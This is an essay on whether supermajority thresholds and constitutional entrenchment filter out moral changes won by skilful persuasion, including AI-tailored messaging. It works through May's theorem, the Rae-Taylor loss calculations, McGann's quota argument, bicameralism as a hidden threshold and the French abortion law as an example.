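# Supermajority and Entrenchment Rules as a Brake on Persuasion-Driven Moral Change

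## What thresholds and entrenchment do to a moral change

A supermajority rule lets a proposal pass only if it wins a set share of votes above one half, such as 60 percent or two thirds. If the proposal falls short, the default holds, which is usually the rule already in force. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to repeal or amend than an ordinary law. Both devices are common. In *Counting the Many*, a history and critique of supermajority rules, Schwartzberg counts sixteen American states that require a supermajority to raise taxes, and observes that constitutions almost everywhere need one to be adopted or amended.

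Some of the rules these barriers protect are moral norms, shared standards of right conduct that a vote can turn into law. Laws on abortion, marriage and the equal treatment of the sexes all contain them. Anyone who wants to change or keep such a norm has to persuade other people, and some persuaders are far more skilful than others. Democratic theorists have long disagreed about high thresholds. The narrower dispute here is whether high thresholds filter out moral changes that succeed through skilful persuasion, including persuasion by AI systems, or mainly protect the people who benefit from the existing norm.

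### Belief, adoption and protection

"Moral change" can mean three events: people come to believe that something different is right, a legislature or electorate adopts the new norm as a public rule, or lawmakers protect that rule against repeal. French abortion law went through all three between 1971 and 2024, according to the dates in *Les 50 ans de la loi Veil*, published by the French government's information site, Vie publique. Opinion changed first. In 1971 hundreds of women declared in a magazine that they had had illegal abortions, and in 1972 the lawyer Gisèle Halimi defended a sixteen-year-old girl, on trial for an abortion after a rape, by attacking the law itself. Adoption followed in November 1974, when the National Assembly voted 284 to 189 to legalise abortion. Parliament passed the law that December as an experiment and confirmed it in 1979. Protection came only in March 2024,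 when the two chambers, sitting together at Versailles, voted 780 to 72 to write the freedom to have an abortion into the constitution. The amendment needed a three-fifths majority, according to International IDEA's *France enshrines the right to abortion in the Constitution* (2024), which also cites a 2023 poll in which 82 percent of the French thought abortion should be legal.

A voting rule directly affects whether a law is adopted and how well it is protected from change, but it has no such direct effect on what people believe. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He points out that a government can sensibly announce that an act will no longer be illegal from 1 January, but that announcing it will no longer be immoral from tomorrow would be close to nonsense. Cane, in *Morality, law and conflicting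 reasons for action*, disputes whether this feature, or any other on Hart's list, clearly separates morality from law. Even if Cane is right, a valid enactment changes the law on the day it takes effect but may not change anyone's mind.

Changing the law may change moral attitudes. Hart allowed that laws can slowly raise or erode a society's morals, though he thought they often fail to. The 2015 US Supreme Court ruling for same-sex marriage let psychologists study this effect. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five rounds. After the ruling, participants perceived more support for same-sex marriage around them, but their own attitudes did not change. In a controlled experiment by the same researchers, telling people that a favourable ruling was likely shifted both attitudes and perceived norms, so the evidence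 is mixed. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on the experiences of sexual minority adults, describes a continuing debate over whether such laws create new attitudes or reflect existing ones.

If a campaign wins over 56 percent of voters but a 60 percent rule stops its proposal, those voters still hold their view, and the campaign can start from 56 percent next year. If laws do shape people's sense of what others approve of, the rule also prevents the new law from making the campaign's view seem more widely approved.

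### One vote under several rules

Under simple majority rule, a proposal to replace an existing norm passes if 56 vote for it and 44 vote against.

Other rules can't be applied from the tally alone. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, argues that "a majority" is incomplete until someone specifies a majority of what. An absolute majority is more than half of everyone entitled to vote. If 100 people are entitled to vote, 56 yes votes are enough. If 120 are entitled and 20 stay away, the same 56 votes fall short of the 61 needed, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against under an absolute rule. In Vermeule's example, 40 members of a 100-member body vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or stay away. The measure passes by simple majority, and would pass even if the rule required two thirds of the votes cast, but it falls short of the 51 votes needed for an absolute majority.

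In the French vote of 1974, the 284 deputies in favour made up 60.04 percent of those who voted for or against, so the bill would have narrowly passed under a rule requiring 60 percent of votes cast. A rule requiring 60 percent of the whole membership would have stopped it, because 284 was 58 percent of the chamber's 490 members.

A supermajority rule raises the fraction of voters a proposal needs to pass. *How to Amend a Constitution?* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2021) defines the rule formally for *n* voters and a fraction δ (delta) of at least one half. The proposal replaces the status quo if more than δ*n* voters prefer it; otherwise the status quo stays. Setting δ at one half gives ordinary majority rule. If δ is 60 percent, 56 votes in 100 are too few, and the 44 opponents form a blocking minority, a group large enough to stop a proposal.

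A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts of the same ballots. An amendment to Australia's constitution needs more than half of the national vote and more than half of the vote in at least four of the six states, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendums 101*. The bill must already have won an absolute majority in both houses of parliament, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Referendums and plebiscites*. Imagine 100 voters spread over two large states of 30 and four small ones of 10. If the 56 supporters include 16 in each large state and 6 in each small one, the proposal wins every state and passes. If they include 24 in each large state and 2 in each small one, it wins only two states and fails with the same national total.

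| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result at 56 to 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More votes for than against | Passes |
| Absolute majority, 100 people entitled to vote | 51 votes | Passes |
| Absolute majority, 120 people entitled to vote | 61 votes | Fails by 5 |
| 60 percent of votes cast | 60 votes | Fails by 4 |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 67 votes | Fails by 11 |
| Double majority on the Australian pattern | 51 votes, and a win in four of six states | Depends on where the 56 live |

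Geographic requirements can be much stricter than Australia's. Winger (2026), in *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*, reports that only 19.7 percent of voters supported an amendment requiring citizens' initiatives to win in all eight of the state's congressional districts. With equal turnout across districts, the rule would have let just over 6 percent of the state's voters block any initiative, provided they all lived in one district.

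### What entrenchment adds

Unlike the rules discussed so far, entrenchment governs how a norm can be removed after it is adopted. Perry (2015), in *Entrenching and Undercutting*, summarises Nick Barber's account, in which an entrenching rule makes a particular law harder to change than it would be under the institution's default rules, its ordinary procedure for changing the law. Barber distinguishes three ways of doing this. The rule may require lawmakers to express themselves in a certain form, for instance by addressing the arguments against the change. It may require them to deliberate for a set time, which Barber thinks suits cases where a legislature might act in a moral panic. Or it may require wider agreement, from more members or from an outside body, as a supermajority requirement for repeal does.

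Suppose the 56 voters win under simple majority rule, and their norm goes into a constitution that only 60 percent can amend. If the norm were an ordinary law, the losing side could repeal it after winning over seven voters. Because it is in the constitution, they need sixteen, which would bring support down to 40. If adopting the norm had also required 60 percent, neither side could have changed the law while support was between 40 and 60 percent, and whichever norm was already law would have stayed in place. With a two-thirds rule, that range runs from one third to two thirds.

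According to KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution* (2026), voters rejected a 60 percent threshold for future constitutional amendments in November 2026 by about 56 to 44, the same split used above. They were defending the existing rule, so 56 percent was more than they needed. Had a 60 percent threshold already been in place and covered its own repeal, the same 56 percent could not have removed it.

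### Two chambers as a hidden supermajority rule

Many legislatures that seem to decide by simple majority in fact require more, because a bill has to pass two chambers. The political scientist Adam Przeworski gives a short proof in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations* (2009). He imagines that voters elect one large assembly, whose members then divide into a lower and an upper house. The assembly has *H* members, of whom *Y* support a bill. The lower house has a share *p\** of all the seats, and a share *p* of the bill's supporters sit there.

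If *p* equals *p\**, supporters are spread across the houses in proportion to seats, and a bare majority of the whole assembly carries both. Now let the method of election send supporters disproportionately to the lower house, so that *p* is larger than *p\**. They win there easily. In the upper house they have (1 − *p*)*Y* votes and need more than half of its (1 − *p\**)*H* seats. Rearranged, the condition for passing both houses is

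*Y/H* > ½ × (1 − *p\**) / (1 − *p*).

In the United States, *p\** is about 0.81. If 86 percent of a bill's supporters sit in the lower house instead of 81 percent, the bill needs the support of about two thirds of the whole assembly.

A small change in how supporters are divided between two houses can defeat a bill with 56–44 support. If the 100 legislators sit in houses of 81 and 19, roughly the American proportions, a bill with 45 supporters in the lower house and 11 in the upper passes both. If two of the upper-house supporters trade places with two lower-house opponents, the bill fails in the upper house by 9 votes to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind.

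Przeworski credits the idea to the legal scholar Saul Levmore, but it is older. Buchanan and Tullock's 1962 chapter *The Bicameral Legislature* concluded that two houses can produce results ranging from those of simple majority voting in one house to those of a unanimity rule. The hidden threshold therefore varies from bill to bill, and no one can read it off the constitution as they could a written 60 percent requirement. Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* calls the arrangement a "quasi-supermajority rule" and adds the American president as a further stage.

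*Testing the Logic of Veto Points*, published by Law & Liberty, rejects the seemingly obvious claim that adding institutions with a veto reduces the amount of legislation. This objection does not affect the algebra, which concerns one bill and legislators with fixed positions. But it is a fair warning against using the algebra to predict the number of laws, because legislators who expect a second hurdle can bargain or write different bills.

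Przeworski also gives some idea of how rare pure majority rule is. In records of legislatures since 1788, only slightly more than half of the annual observations are of single-chamber legislatures, and many of these faced a president or monarch who could block or delay laws. At the end of the twentieth century, about 80 percent of representative institutions had a second chamber with some power over legislation, such a president or monarch, or both. In most countries, a 60 percent threshold on moral questions would therefore add to an existing barrier.

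### The worry about persuasion, and the reply

A case can win over 56 voters in 100 without being right. A persuader, meaning a person, organisation or AI system that chooses what voters hear to bring about a given result, can leave out the best objections or rely on one moving but atypical story. Doing this well across a whole electorate used to take money and a large staff. A language model can draft a different message for each voter, based on what the persuader knows about them, at very little cost and for any number of causes at once. The low cost does not show how far such messages move moral opinion, which has to be measured. But if they move it even a few points, narrow majorities become easier to manufacture, and it is natural to want a margin of safety.

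One drawback of requiring a larger margin is that it applies to every proposal. Schwartzberg describes the defeat of the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US constitution but was ratified by only thirty-five of the thirty-eight states it needed. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly of randomly chosen members spent months studying electoral reform. Its proposal carried 77 of 79 districts and won 57.7 percent of the vote, but failed because the government had required 60 percent. Schwartzberg contrasts these cases with one that seems to favour high thresholds, California's Proposition 8 of 2008, which took away same-sex couples' right to marry with 52.3 percent of the vote. A 60 percent rule would have saved that right, but it would also have stopped a majority of the same size from granting it.

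Skilful persuasion is not evidence of a bad cause either. Halimi argued skilfully for the defence at the 1972 trial, and most French people now endorse the result. Defenders of an old norm can also hire persuaders, and a supermajority threshold makes their work easier. If 62 percent of voters favour a change, opponents must win over twelve voters in every hundred to stop it under simple majority rule, where a tie leaves the old norm in place. Under a rule requiring 60 percent, they need only three. Przeworski objects that supermajority rules protect every existing arrangement, including ordinary vested interests. In principle, a rule could favour a named option instead, such as by extending a right unless two thirds object, but Przeworski knows of no example.

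These considerations have led to three positions. Defenders of simple majority rule hold that the side with more votes should decide moral questions, and they can cite May's theorem, which shows that majority rule is the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions. Defenders of a higher threshold hold that well over half of voters should agree to a new moral norm before it binds everyone, because mistakes about such norms are grave and a broad majority is harder to manufacture. Others would slow the decision down with waiting periods, repeated votes or organised deliberation, and then let a majority decide. Schwartzberg's "complex-majoritarian institutions", which are designed to help citizens form reflective judgments, are an example of this third position.

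Thresholds can make change rarer. DeCock (2026), in *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*, checked the recent record in South Dakota, where voters were about to decide on a 60 percent requirement for constitutional amendments. None of the ballot measures that had passed there in the previous five years had won more than 60 percent, so a rule requiring more than that for every measure would have stopped them all. The totals don't show whether those measures deserved to pass, which leaves open whether a threshold sorts good changes from bad ones or only reduces their number.

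## The case for deciding moral questions by simple majority

Waldron (2014), in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, groups the usual arguments for majority decision by whether they appeal to efficiency, the likelihood of finding the right answer, or fairness. On moral questions, the case rests mostly on fairness, because people who disagree about what is right also tend to disagree about which past votes came out well, but they may still accept a fair way of settling the matter.

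### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, when there are two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. Suppose there are *n* voters. Each voter *i* casts a vote *d*ᵢ, which is 1 for the new norm, −1 for the old one and 0 for indifference. A voting rule is a function *f* that turns the whole list of votes into a result: 1 if the new norm wins, −1 if the old norm wins and 0 if they tie. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, sets out May's conditions in this form:

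- Decisiveness: *f* gives exactly one result for every possible list of votes. A tie counts as a result.
- Anonymity: if voters swap ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: *f*(−*d*₁, …, −*d*ₙ) = −*f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ). If everyone changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the new norm is tied or winning, and one voter moves towards it while the others stay put, the new norm wins.

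Majority rule meets all four conditions, and a short proof shows that no other rule does. Anonymity means that only the totals matter, because any two lists with the same totals are rearrangements of each other. Suppose the two sides have equal support and the rule gives the win to the new norm. If everyone changes sides, neutrality requires the old norm to win. But the totals are the same, so anonymity requires the new norm to win again. A decisive rule can't give both results. The same reasoning excludes a win for the old norm, so equal support must produce a tie.

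Any list of votes with a one-vote lead can be made from a tied list by moving one indifferent voter to the leading side. Positive responsiveness turns that tie into a win, so a one-vote lead is enough. Larger leads also win, because a winning option still wins when it gains supporters. By neutrality, the same is true when the old norm is ahead, so the rule is majority rule.

Under a four-fifths rule, a new norm needs four votes from five voters. If three support it, the old norm stands. If all five then switch sides, two support the new norm, and the old norm still stands. Neutrality requires the result to reverse when every voter switches sides, so the four-fifths rule violates neutrality. It meets the other three conditions because it always gives a result, any four supporters are enough, and an extra supporter never makes the new norm lose.

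A symmetrical special-majority rule could require four votes for either option and leave the matter undecided if neither gets them. This restores neutrality but violates positive responsiveness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out. If support for the new norm rises from two votes to three, the matter is still undecided.

| Votes for the new norm, out of five | Simple majority | Four votes needed for the new norm | Four votes needed for either norm |
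|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New | New | New |
| 4 | New | New | New |
| 3 | New | Old | No decision |
| 2 | Old | Old | No decision |
| 1 | Old | Old | Old |
| 0 | Old | Old | Old |

None of the four conditions follows from the others. For each one, Hansen gives a rule that violates it and satisfies the other three. A rule that counts one person's ballot twice fails only anonymity, for example, and a two-thirds requirement for one of the options fails only neutrality. Someone who wants a higher threshold for moral change can therefore accept most of May's conditions while disputing whether the rule should treat the old norm and the new one equally.

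### The chance of being on the losing side

A second argument starts from the interests of a single voter who has to choose a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, imagines a committee of *n* members in which *k* votes are enough to impose a policy. A member loses when a change she wants fails or a change she opposes passes. Rae finds that majority rule minimizes the combined chance of these two events. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proves the general case, assuming that the member does not know what anyone's future preferences will be and that members vote independently.

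Suppose there are five members, each as likely to vote yes as no, and three votes are enough to pass a proposal. If a given member votes yes, the proposal fails only when at most one of the other four agrees, which happens in 5 cases out of 16. She votes yes half the time, so the chance that a proposal she supports fails is 5 in 32. The chance that one she opposes passes is the same. She is therefore on the winning side 11 times in 16, the figure Rae gives.

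| Votes needed, out of five | A change she wants fails | A change she opposes passes | Total chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5/32 | 5/32 | 10/32 |
| 4 | 11/32 | 1/32 | 12/32 |
| 5 | 15/32 | 0 | 15/32 |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four spares her four unwanted changes in every 32 votes, but six changes she wants now fail. She is worse off if both kinds of loss are equally bad for her. Rae assumes that they are. He also assumes that every issue arouses equally strong feelings, because he thought the problem of intensity theoretically intractable. He adds in a note that a conservative would probably count unwanted change as worse than unwanted stability.

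In the five-member committee, the four-vote rule becomes the better choice once an unwanted change is more than one and a half times as bad as an unwanted failure to change. The break-even ratio is lower in larger groups. With 101 voters and a 60 percent rule, it is about 1.16. Voters who decide as if by tossing coins almost never produce 61 votes out of 101, so the 60 percent rule blocks nearly everything, and majority rule puts each person on the winning side only about 54 percent of the time. Real electorates don't behave like this, but the calculation shows how much the argument for majority rule depends on treating wrongful change and wrongful inaction as equally bad. People who want a higher threshold for moral change deny that they are.

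Majoritarians can reasonably reply that the harm from inaction is easy to overlook because nobody has to vote for it. A woman imprisoned under an old abortion law loses as much as anyone does under a new law. A voter who doesn't know which side of the next dispute she will be on has no obvious reason to fear one loss more than the other, so anyone who wants to weigh them differently has to justify doing so.

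Voters may also differ in how much they have at stake, whereas the Rae-Taylor result assumes equal stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a generalisation by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that drops this assumption. To maximise total welfare, each vote should be weighted in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose. Suppose three people favour a change, with one unit at stake each, and two oppose it, with two units each. Majority rule passes the change and satisfies three units of interest, while the weighted rule rejects it and satisfies four. A supermajority rule is a poor substitute for such weights because it favours whoever prefers the status quo, however little they have at stake.

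The result also depends on members voting independently. If three of the five members agree to settle each proposal among themselves and then vote as a block, Rae calculates that each of them wins 12 times in 16 instead of 11. The two outsiders win half the time, the same as if they never voted.

### Losers who can win later

Lasting voting blocs are the usual reason for thinking that minorities need a veto. Hyland, in *Majority rule*, describes a society of Reds and Blues in which every Red always votes one way and every Blue the other. If there are more Reds, the Blues lose every vote, and it is little comfort to them that the average voter wins more often than not. Hyland mentions Catholic nationalists in Northern Ireland, whose position some theorists have regarded as close to disenfranchisement. Hyland also reports the political theorist Brian Barry's answer that each member of the losing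 group has as much power as anyone else, because power is a potential to affect results and the other side has more people using theirs. Barry may be right about the meaning of "power", but the Blues would still lose every vote.

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that majority rule protects minorities better than any higher threshold, because it makes bad outcomes easier to overturn. His argument concerns bargaining over several possible policies, where the winning coalition can change from one vote to the next.

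McGann places eight voters at the corners of a triangle: three at *a*, three at *b* and two at *c*. Each point in the triangle is a possible policy, and voters prefer policies closer to their own corner. Under majority rule a proposal needs five votes, which any two of the groups can supply. Whichever policy is in force, some pair of groups can find another that both prefer. The two voters at *c* therefore have as much bargaining power as either larger group, since each of those groups may need them to form a majority.

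If the quota rises to six, the groups at *a* and *b* can still pass a proposal together, but neither can pass one with *c*, because that coalition has only five votes. Policies on the line between *a* and *b* become impossible to defeat, since any move away from them hurts at least one of the two large groups. Nobody has to offer the voters at *c* anything, so the higher quota takes away the smallest group's influence even though it sounds more protective.

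At a quota of seven, a proposal needs support from all three groups. No policy inside the triangle can then be defeated, because any move away from it makes at least one group worse off. If the current policy is at *a*, the five voters at *b* and *c* can't move it. Each group has a veto, but the veto is worth most to the group that already has what it wants. The voters at *c* can use theirs to block a worse policy but not to get a better one.

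McGann then generalises by supposing that you choose a quota without knowing who you will be or what the status quo will be, and judge each quota by the worst outcome it could leave you stuck with. You are stuck with an outcome if no coalition that includes you is large enough to replace it. Raising the quota makes some coalitions too small and makes none newly large enough. The set of outcomes you can't escape therefore stays the same or grows, so the worst of them can only stay as bad or get worse. Quotas below a half are unworkable because two incompatible proposals could both pass, so majority rule is the lowest workable quota and, by this test, the safest.

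High quotas can also make people defend policies they dislike. A blocking minority may reject a moderate reform its members prefer to the status quo because they expect it to be followed by reforms they would not accept. McGann cites laboratory voting experiments in which this happened. Moral disputes seem especially prone to it, since both sides often treat a small concession as the start of a larger one.

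If a clever campaign persuades a majority to adopt a norm they later regret, simple majority rule lets them repeal it as easily as they adopted it. A higher threshold might have kept the norm from being adopted, but if it is adopted anyway, the same threshold can prevent people who have changed their minds from repealing it. McGann adds that nobody can be sure what a constitution will end up protecting, because courts reinterpret laws and changes in technology and social attitudes alter their effects.

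How well this carries over to moral questions depends on the question. The voters at *c* are safe at a quota of five because they can trade. In a single yes-or-no vote on whether abortion should be legal, there may be nothing to trade, and the losing side has to change minds instead. Reds and Blues who disagree about everything can't form shifting coalitions either. McGann's argument depends on divisions that cut across one another, so that people who oppose each other on one issue need each other on the next. He points to small European democracies, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, where parties govern in varying combinations and share power without giving minorities a formal veto.

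Some losses also outlast the majority that caused them. Hyland gives the example of a vote that takes away a group's right to vote, leaving its members unable to join any coalition to win it back. Many majoritarians would exempt such decisions from majority rule because they think the rule gets its authority from everyone being able to take part. This exception is narrower than a high threshold for every new moral norm, and it would apply to old laws that exclude people as well as new ones.

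### Equal respect when people disagree

Jeremy Waldron argues from what citizens owe one another, rather than from what a voter stands to lose, as McGann and Rae do. Thoughtful people disagree in good faith on moral questions and have no agreed test of who is right, but they still need to live under the same laws. In a passage that Eisgruber (2002) discusses in *Democracy and Disagreement*, Waldron defends majority decision because it gives each person's view as much weight as it can have while everyone else's has the same. Giving some views less weight because they are supposedly mistaken would assume an answer to the question in dispute.

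Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that people are fallible. People's moral judgements tend to reflect their interests and background, usually without their noticing. If my view counts for less than yours, I have good reason to suspect that the law will suit you better than me. An equal say can't remove anyone's bias, but it lets everyone, including those who lose, see that their society treats them as equals. Some democrats add that everyone shares a duty to work out what justice requires, so shutting people out of the decision stops them from doing their part.

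A defender of a 60 percent rule can accept nearly all of this and point out that the rule also gives everyone one vote of equal weight. A fair lottery treats everyone equally too, as in the case Hyland takes from the political theorist Jack Lively, where one randomly drawn ballot decides. Nobody has an advantage before the draw, yet few people would want to settle abortion law this way. Equal treatment of voters is therefore not enough to justify majority rule. The argument also requires that no option start with an advantage and that additional supporters make a difference.

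Majoritarians argue that a rule favouring the status quo also favours the voters who prefer it. Every ballot formally has the same weight, but a vote to keep the existing norm has more effect than a vote to change it. If change requires 60 of 100 votes, 41 people who like the norm defeat 59 who don't, but if the two groups exchanged opinions, the 59 would win.

Leaving the old norm in place is also a decision that binds people who reject it. Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* criticises the ideal of governing only by consent, which has often been used to justify requiring near-unanimity. If keeping a policy required everyone's consent, just as changing it does, a divided society could neither keep nor change it. Advocates of near-unanimous consent avoid this problem only by exempting the status quo from the consent requirement.

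Eisgruber says that another part of Waldron's book influenced him greatly, but he disputes the claim that disagreement alone obliges a democratic government to be neutral, with majority voting as the right form of neutrality. The political theorist Charles Beitz had already objected that deriving majority rule directly from equal respect takes too narrow a view of respect, which also covers how decisions affect people. Beitz has a point, since a majority that votes to deny a minority the right to marry counts every ballot equally but may still fail to treat the minority's members as equals. Waldron would answer that people disagree about which outcomes show disrespect, so they still need a way to decide. This shows that someone must have the last word, but not that a bare majority must have it in every case, since a high threshold also leaves the last word with voters.

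### Minority vetoes and undecided votes

Goodin and List (2003) prove in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that a society can let minorities block decisions and still treat the old norm and the new one alike only if it accepts that some votes will settle nothing. They consider three features that people might want in a voting rule: a veto for some group smaller than half, neutrality between the options, and no ties when one option has more votes than the other. A rule can have any two of these features, but not all three.

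If any two of five voters can block a new norm, a neutral rule must also let any two block the old one. When the vote is three to two for the new norm, its two opponents block it and its three supporters block the old norm, so the result is a tie despite the majority. To break the tie, the voters must either give up the veto, which returns them to majority rule, or keep it for one side only, which gives them an ordinary supermajority rule.

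| Rule | Minority veto | Neutrality | No ties despite a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supermajority with a default | Yes | No | Yes |
| Symmetrical special majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Goodin and List also show that if a rule never declares a tie when one option leads, the number of voters needed to block a change and the number needed to block the status quo must add up to at least the whole electorate. With 100 voters, if 41 can block a new norm, it takes at least 59 to stop the old one from continuing, and under a 60 percent rule it takes 60. Letting smaller minorities block change therefore makes it harder for those same minorities to repeal a law that harms them.

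The symmetrical rule avoids this unfairness, but it needs a sensible third option for cases where neither side reaches the threshold. Goodin and List's example, a medicine with mild benefits and mild side effects, has one. The state approves the medicine if it is 90 percent certain that it works, and bans it if it is 90 percent certain that it does more harm than good. Otherwise, shops can sell it as a folk remedy without official approval. Some moral questions also have a third option. A country could let its regions decide, and Goodin and List suggest such delegation in federal systems, or leaving undecided matters to judges. But a doctor needs to know whether an abortion is legal tomorrow, and whoever decides that while the voters are deadlocked is in effect choosing a default.

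### Whether a head start can be justified

In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, the legal scholar Michael Rappaport accepts May's theorem, which proves that a supermajority rule favours one option, but denies that this settles anything. The theorem doesn't show that favouring an option is wrong, only that it needs a justification. Rappaport compares the rule to a diet. A person who tends to overeat may sensibly make it harder to decide to eat than to decide not to. In the same way, he argues, if special interests push for public spending more than they push against it, a three-fifths rule for spending can correct the imbalance.

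This reply is logically right, and admirers of majority rule largely concede it. Goodin and List write that an ordinary supermajority rule requires one reason for its bias and another for the size of that bias. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, call neutrality a natural requirement in elections because it keeps the rules from discriminating between candidates. In the 2008 version, they allow that constitutional amendments may be different, and that one might want to change a constitution only with overwhelming support.

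However, a justification for a supermajority rule has to explain why the status quo should have an advantage. Rappaport's argument about spending does this by identifying a pressure that works mainly in one direction, which the rule would counteract. A worry about persuasion would justify a supermajority threshold for new moral norms in the same way only if persuasion mainly favoured new norms, but defenders of old norms can hire persuaders too. Supporters of a higher threshold also have other grounds, such as the gravity of moral mistakes, that don't depend on who does the persuading.

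Rappaport goes further and holds that democracy itself must be justified by its results, so an abstract idea of equality is not a good enough reason to keep an inferior procedure. Waldron disagrees. People can agree on some measures of success for public spending, but the two sides on abortion or marriage would judge the results in opposite ways. If one side chose a threshold for its good results, the other would see it as a way to keep their view out of the law. The demand for a justification is therefore harder to meet on moral questions than Rappaport's examples suggest, though not impossible.

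### More options, and what happens before the vote

May's theorem applies to choices between two options, but moral questions often have more. Suppose three voters are choosing among three laws, *x*, *y* and *z*. One voter ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, another *y*, *z*, *x*, and the last *z*, *x*, *y*. Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. Whichever law they adopt, a majority would rather have a different one. If they vote on two of the laws and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result without changing anyone's opinion.

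Cycles like this are less likely when the options lie along a single line, for example from a complete ban through a restricted permission to a general one, and each voter likes a law less the further it is from their favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist Duncan Black's proof that majority voting then produces no cycles and that the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. Whoever drafts the question still has a good deal of power. Hyland suggests that a society could settle its divorce law through a series of two-way votes, starting with whether marriages may end at all. Suppose 40 voters in 100 want no divorce, 35 want it only for grave reasons such as cruelty, and 25 want it on request. A vote on whether to permit divorce in some form passes by 60 to 40. If the 35 would rather keep the ban than allow divorce on request, a ballot offering only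 divorce on request fails by 75 to 25.

With three or more options, majority rule is also no longer the only rule that meets May's conditions. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that several others do, including plurality voting and adding up rankings. Dasgupta and Maskin defend majority rule differently. They compare rules that are anonymous and neutral and that respect unanimous preferences, and ask how often each one avoids cycles and produces a consistent ranking. Majority rule does so for the widest range of possible opinions, and a two-thirds rule does worse. But when they replace neutrality with a weaker condition, a unanimity rule with a fixed order of precedence among the options performs best on a similar test. Their mathematics supports majority rule if the options start on an equal footing and something close to the opposite if they don't, but it doesn't establish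 which assumption to make.

The ballots in May's theorem also don't record how strongly people feel. Hyland imagines a vote in which 51 percent slightly prefer an option that would be a disaster for the other 49 percent, and under majority rule the 51 percent win. Giving strong feelings more weight would give everyone a reason to exaggerate, and such feelings can come from never having considered the other side. McGann thinks legislatures handle differences in intensity better than referendums do, because a minority can give way on matters it cares little about in return for votes on the one it cares about most.

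For a society worried about persuasion, the theorem's most important omission is how people came to hold their opinions. The theorem starts from a list of votes, so a vote that follows months of reading counts the same as one that follows a single misleading advertisement. Positive responsiveness means that when the vote is tied, a persuader who changes one voter's mind decides the result. A supermajority rule counts the same ballots, which don't record how voters formed their opinions, so it can filter out changes won by persuasion only if those changes tend to win smaller majorities than changes won by good reasons.

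## The case for making new moral norms clear a higher bar

Przeworski lists three possible grounds for giving up neutrality and giving the old norm an advantage: rights, knowledge and prudence. A society may hold that certain rights, such as property, deserve protection from majorities. It may think it knows the correct answer to some questions, from God or from experts, whatever voters prefer. Or it may regard some mistakes as worse than others, as criminal courts do when they presume innocence, and so favour the familiar over the untried.

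Rights and knowledge give little support to a general threshold. A right can lie on the side of the new norm as easily as the old one, and a supermajority rule protects it only if it is already law. If a society really knew the answer to a moral question, it would have no need to vote on it, and in disputes over abortion or marriage both sides think they know. Prudence is more promising because it is about change as such. The prudential case has four premises:

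1. A new moral norm binds everyone, and some norms are hard to undo.
2. Wrongly adopting such a norm does more harm than wrongly keeping the old one for a while longer.
3. A narrow majority gives little assurance that the change is right, or that people will go on wanting it, because a skilful campaign can produce one.
4. A large majority gives more assurance.

If all four claims are true, a change that is hard to undo should need more than a bare majority. Different writers have defended different parts of this argument, but few were writing specifically about moral norms.

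### Rules that have to last

Rappaport argues in Law & Liberty that a constitutional provision needs to be better than an ordinary law, because it has to work for a long time and only a supermajority can repeal it. Requiring a supermajority to adopt it is supposed to ensure that it is better. *Countersupermajoritarianism* (Bloom and Tebbe, 2015), a critical review of the book Rappaport wrote with the legal scholar John McGinnis, summarizes why McGinnis and Rappaport expect this. In their view, high thresholds make politics more stable, encourage consensus and protect minorities from sudden changes. People who vote on a lasting rule also have a reason to be fair, because they might belong to a vulnerable minority by the time it affects them.

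This last reason is weaker for many moral questions than for, say, the powers of a court. A voter past childbearing age knows she will never need an abortion, and most people know whether they might want to marry someone of their own sex.

Even people who don't know whether they will gain or lose from a change may choose a poor voting rule for it. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* reports an experiment in which groups of five chose voting rules for 21 different distributions of gains and losses, before any member knew what the change would be worth to them. Their choices leaned towards balanced rules, which gave minorities too little protection and substantially reduced welfare. Supporters of high thresholds could cite this as evidence that people undervalue minority protection, but a low threshold can also protect a minority. One of the rules on offer let a single yes vote enact the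 change, which protects a minority that badly needs it. A supermajority requirement would leave the same minority worse off.

McGinnis and Rappaport's argument also depends on repeal being difficult. If a moral norm is an ordinary law, a simple majority can repeal it, so there is less reason to make it harder to adopt. Their reasoning supports a high threshold for adding a norm to a constitution that is hard to amend. It would apply to the 2024 French abortion amendment but not to the 1974 abortion law.

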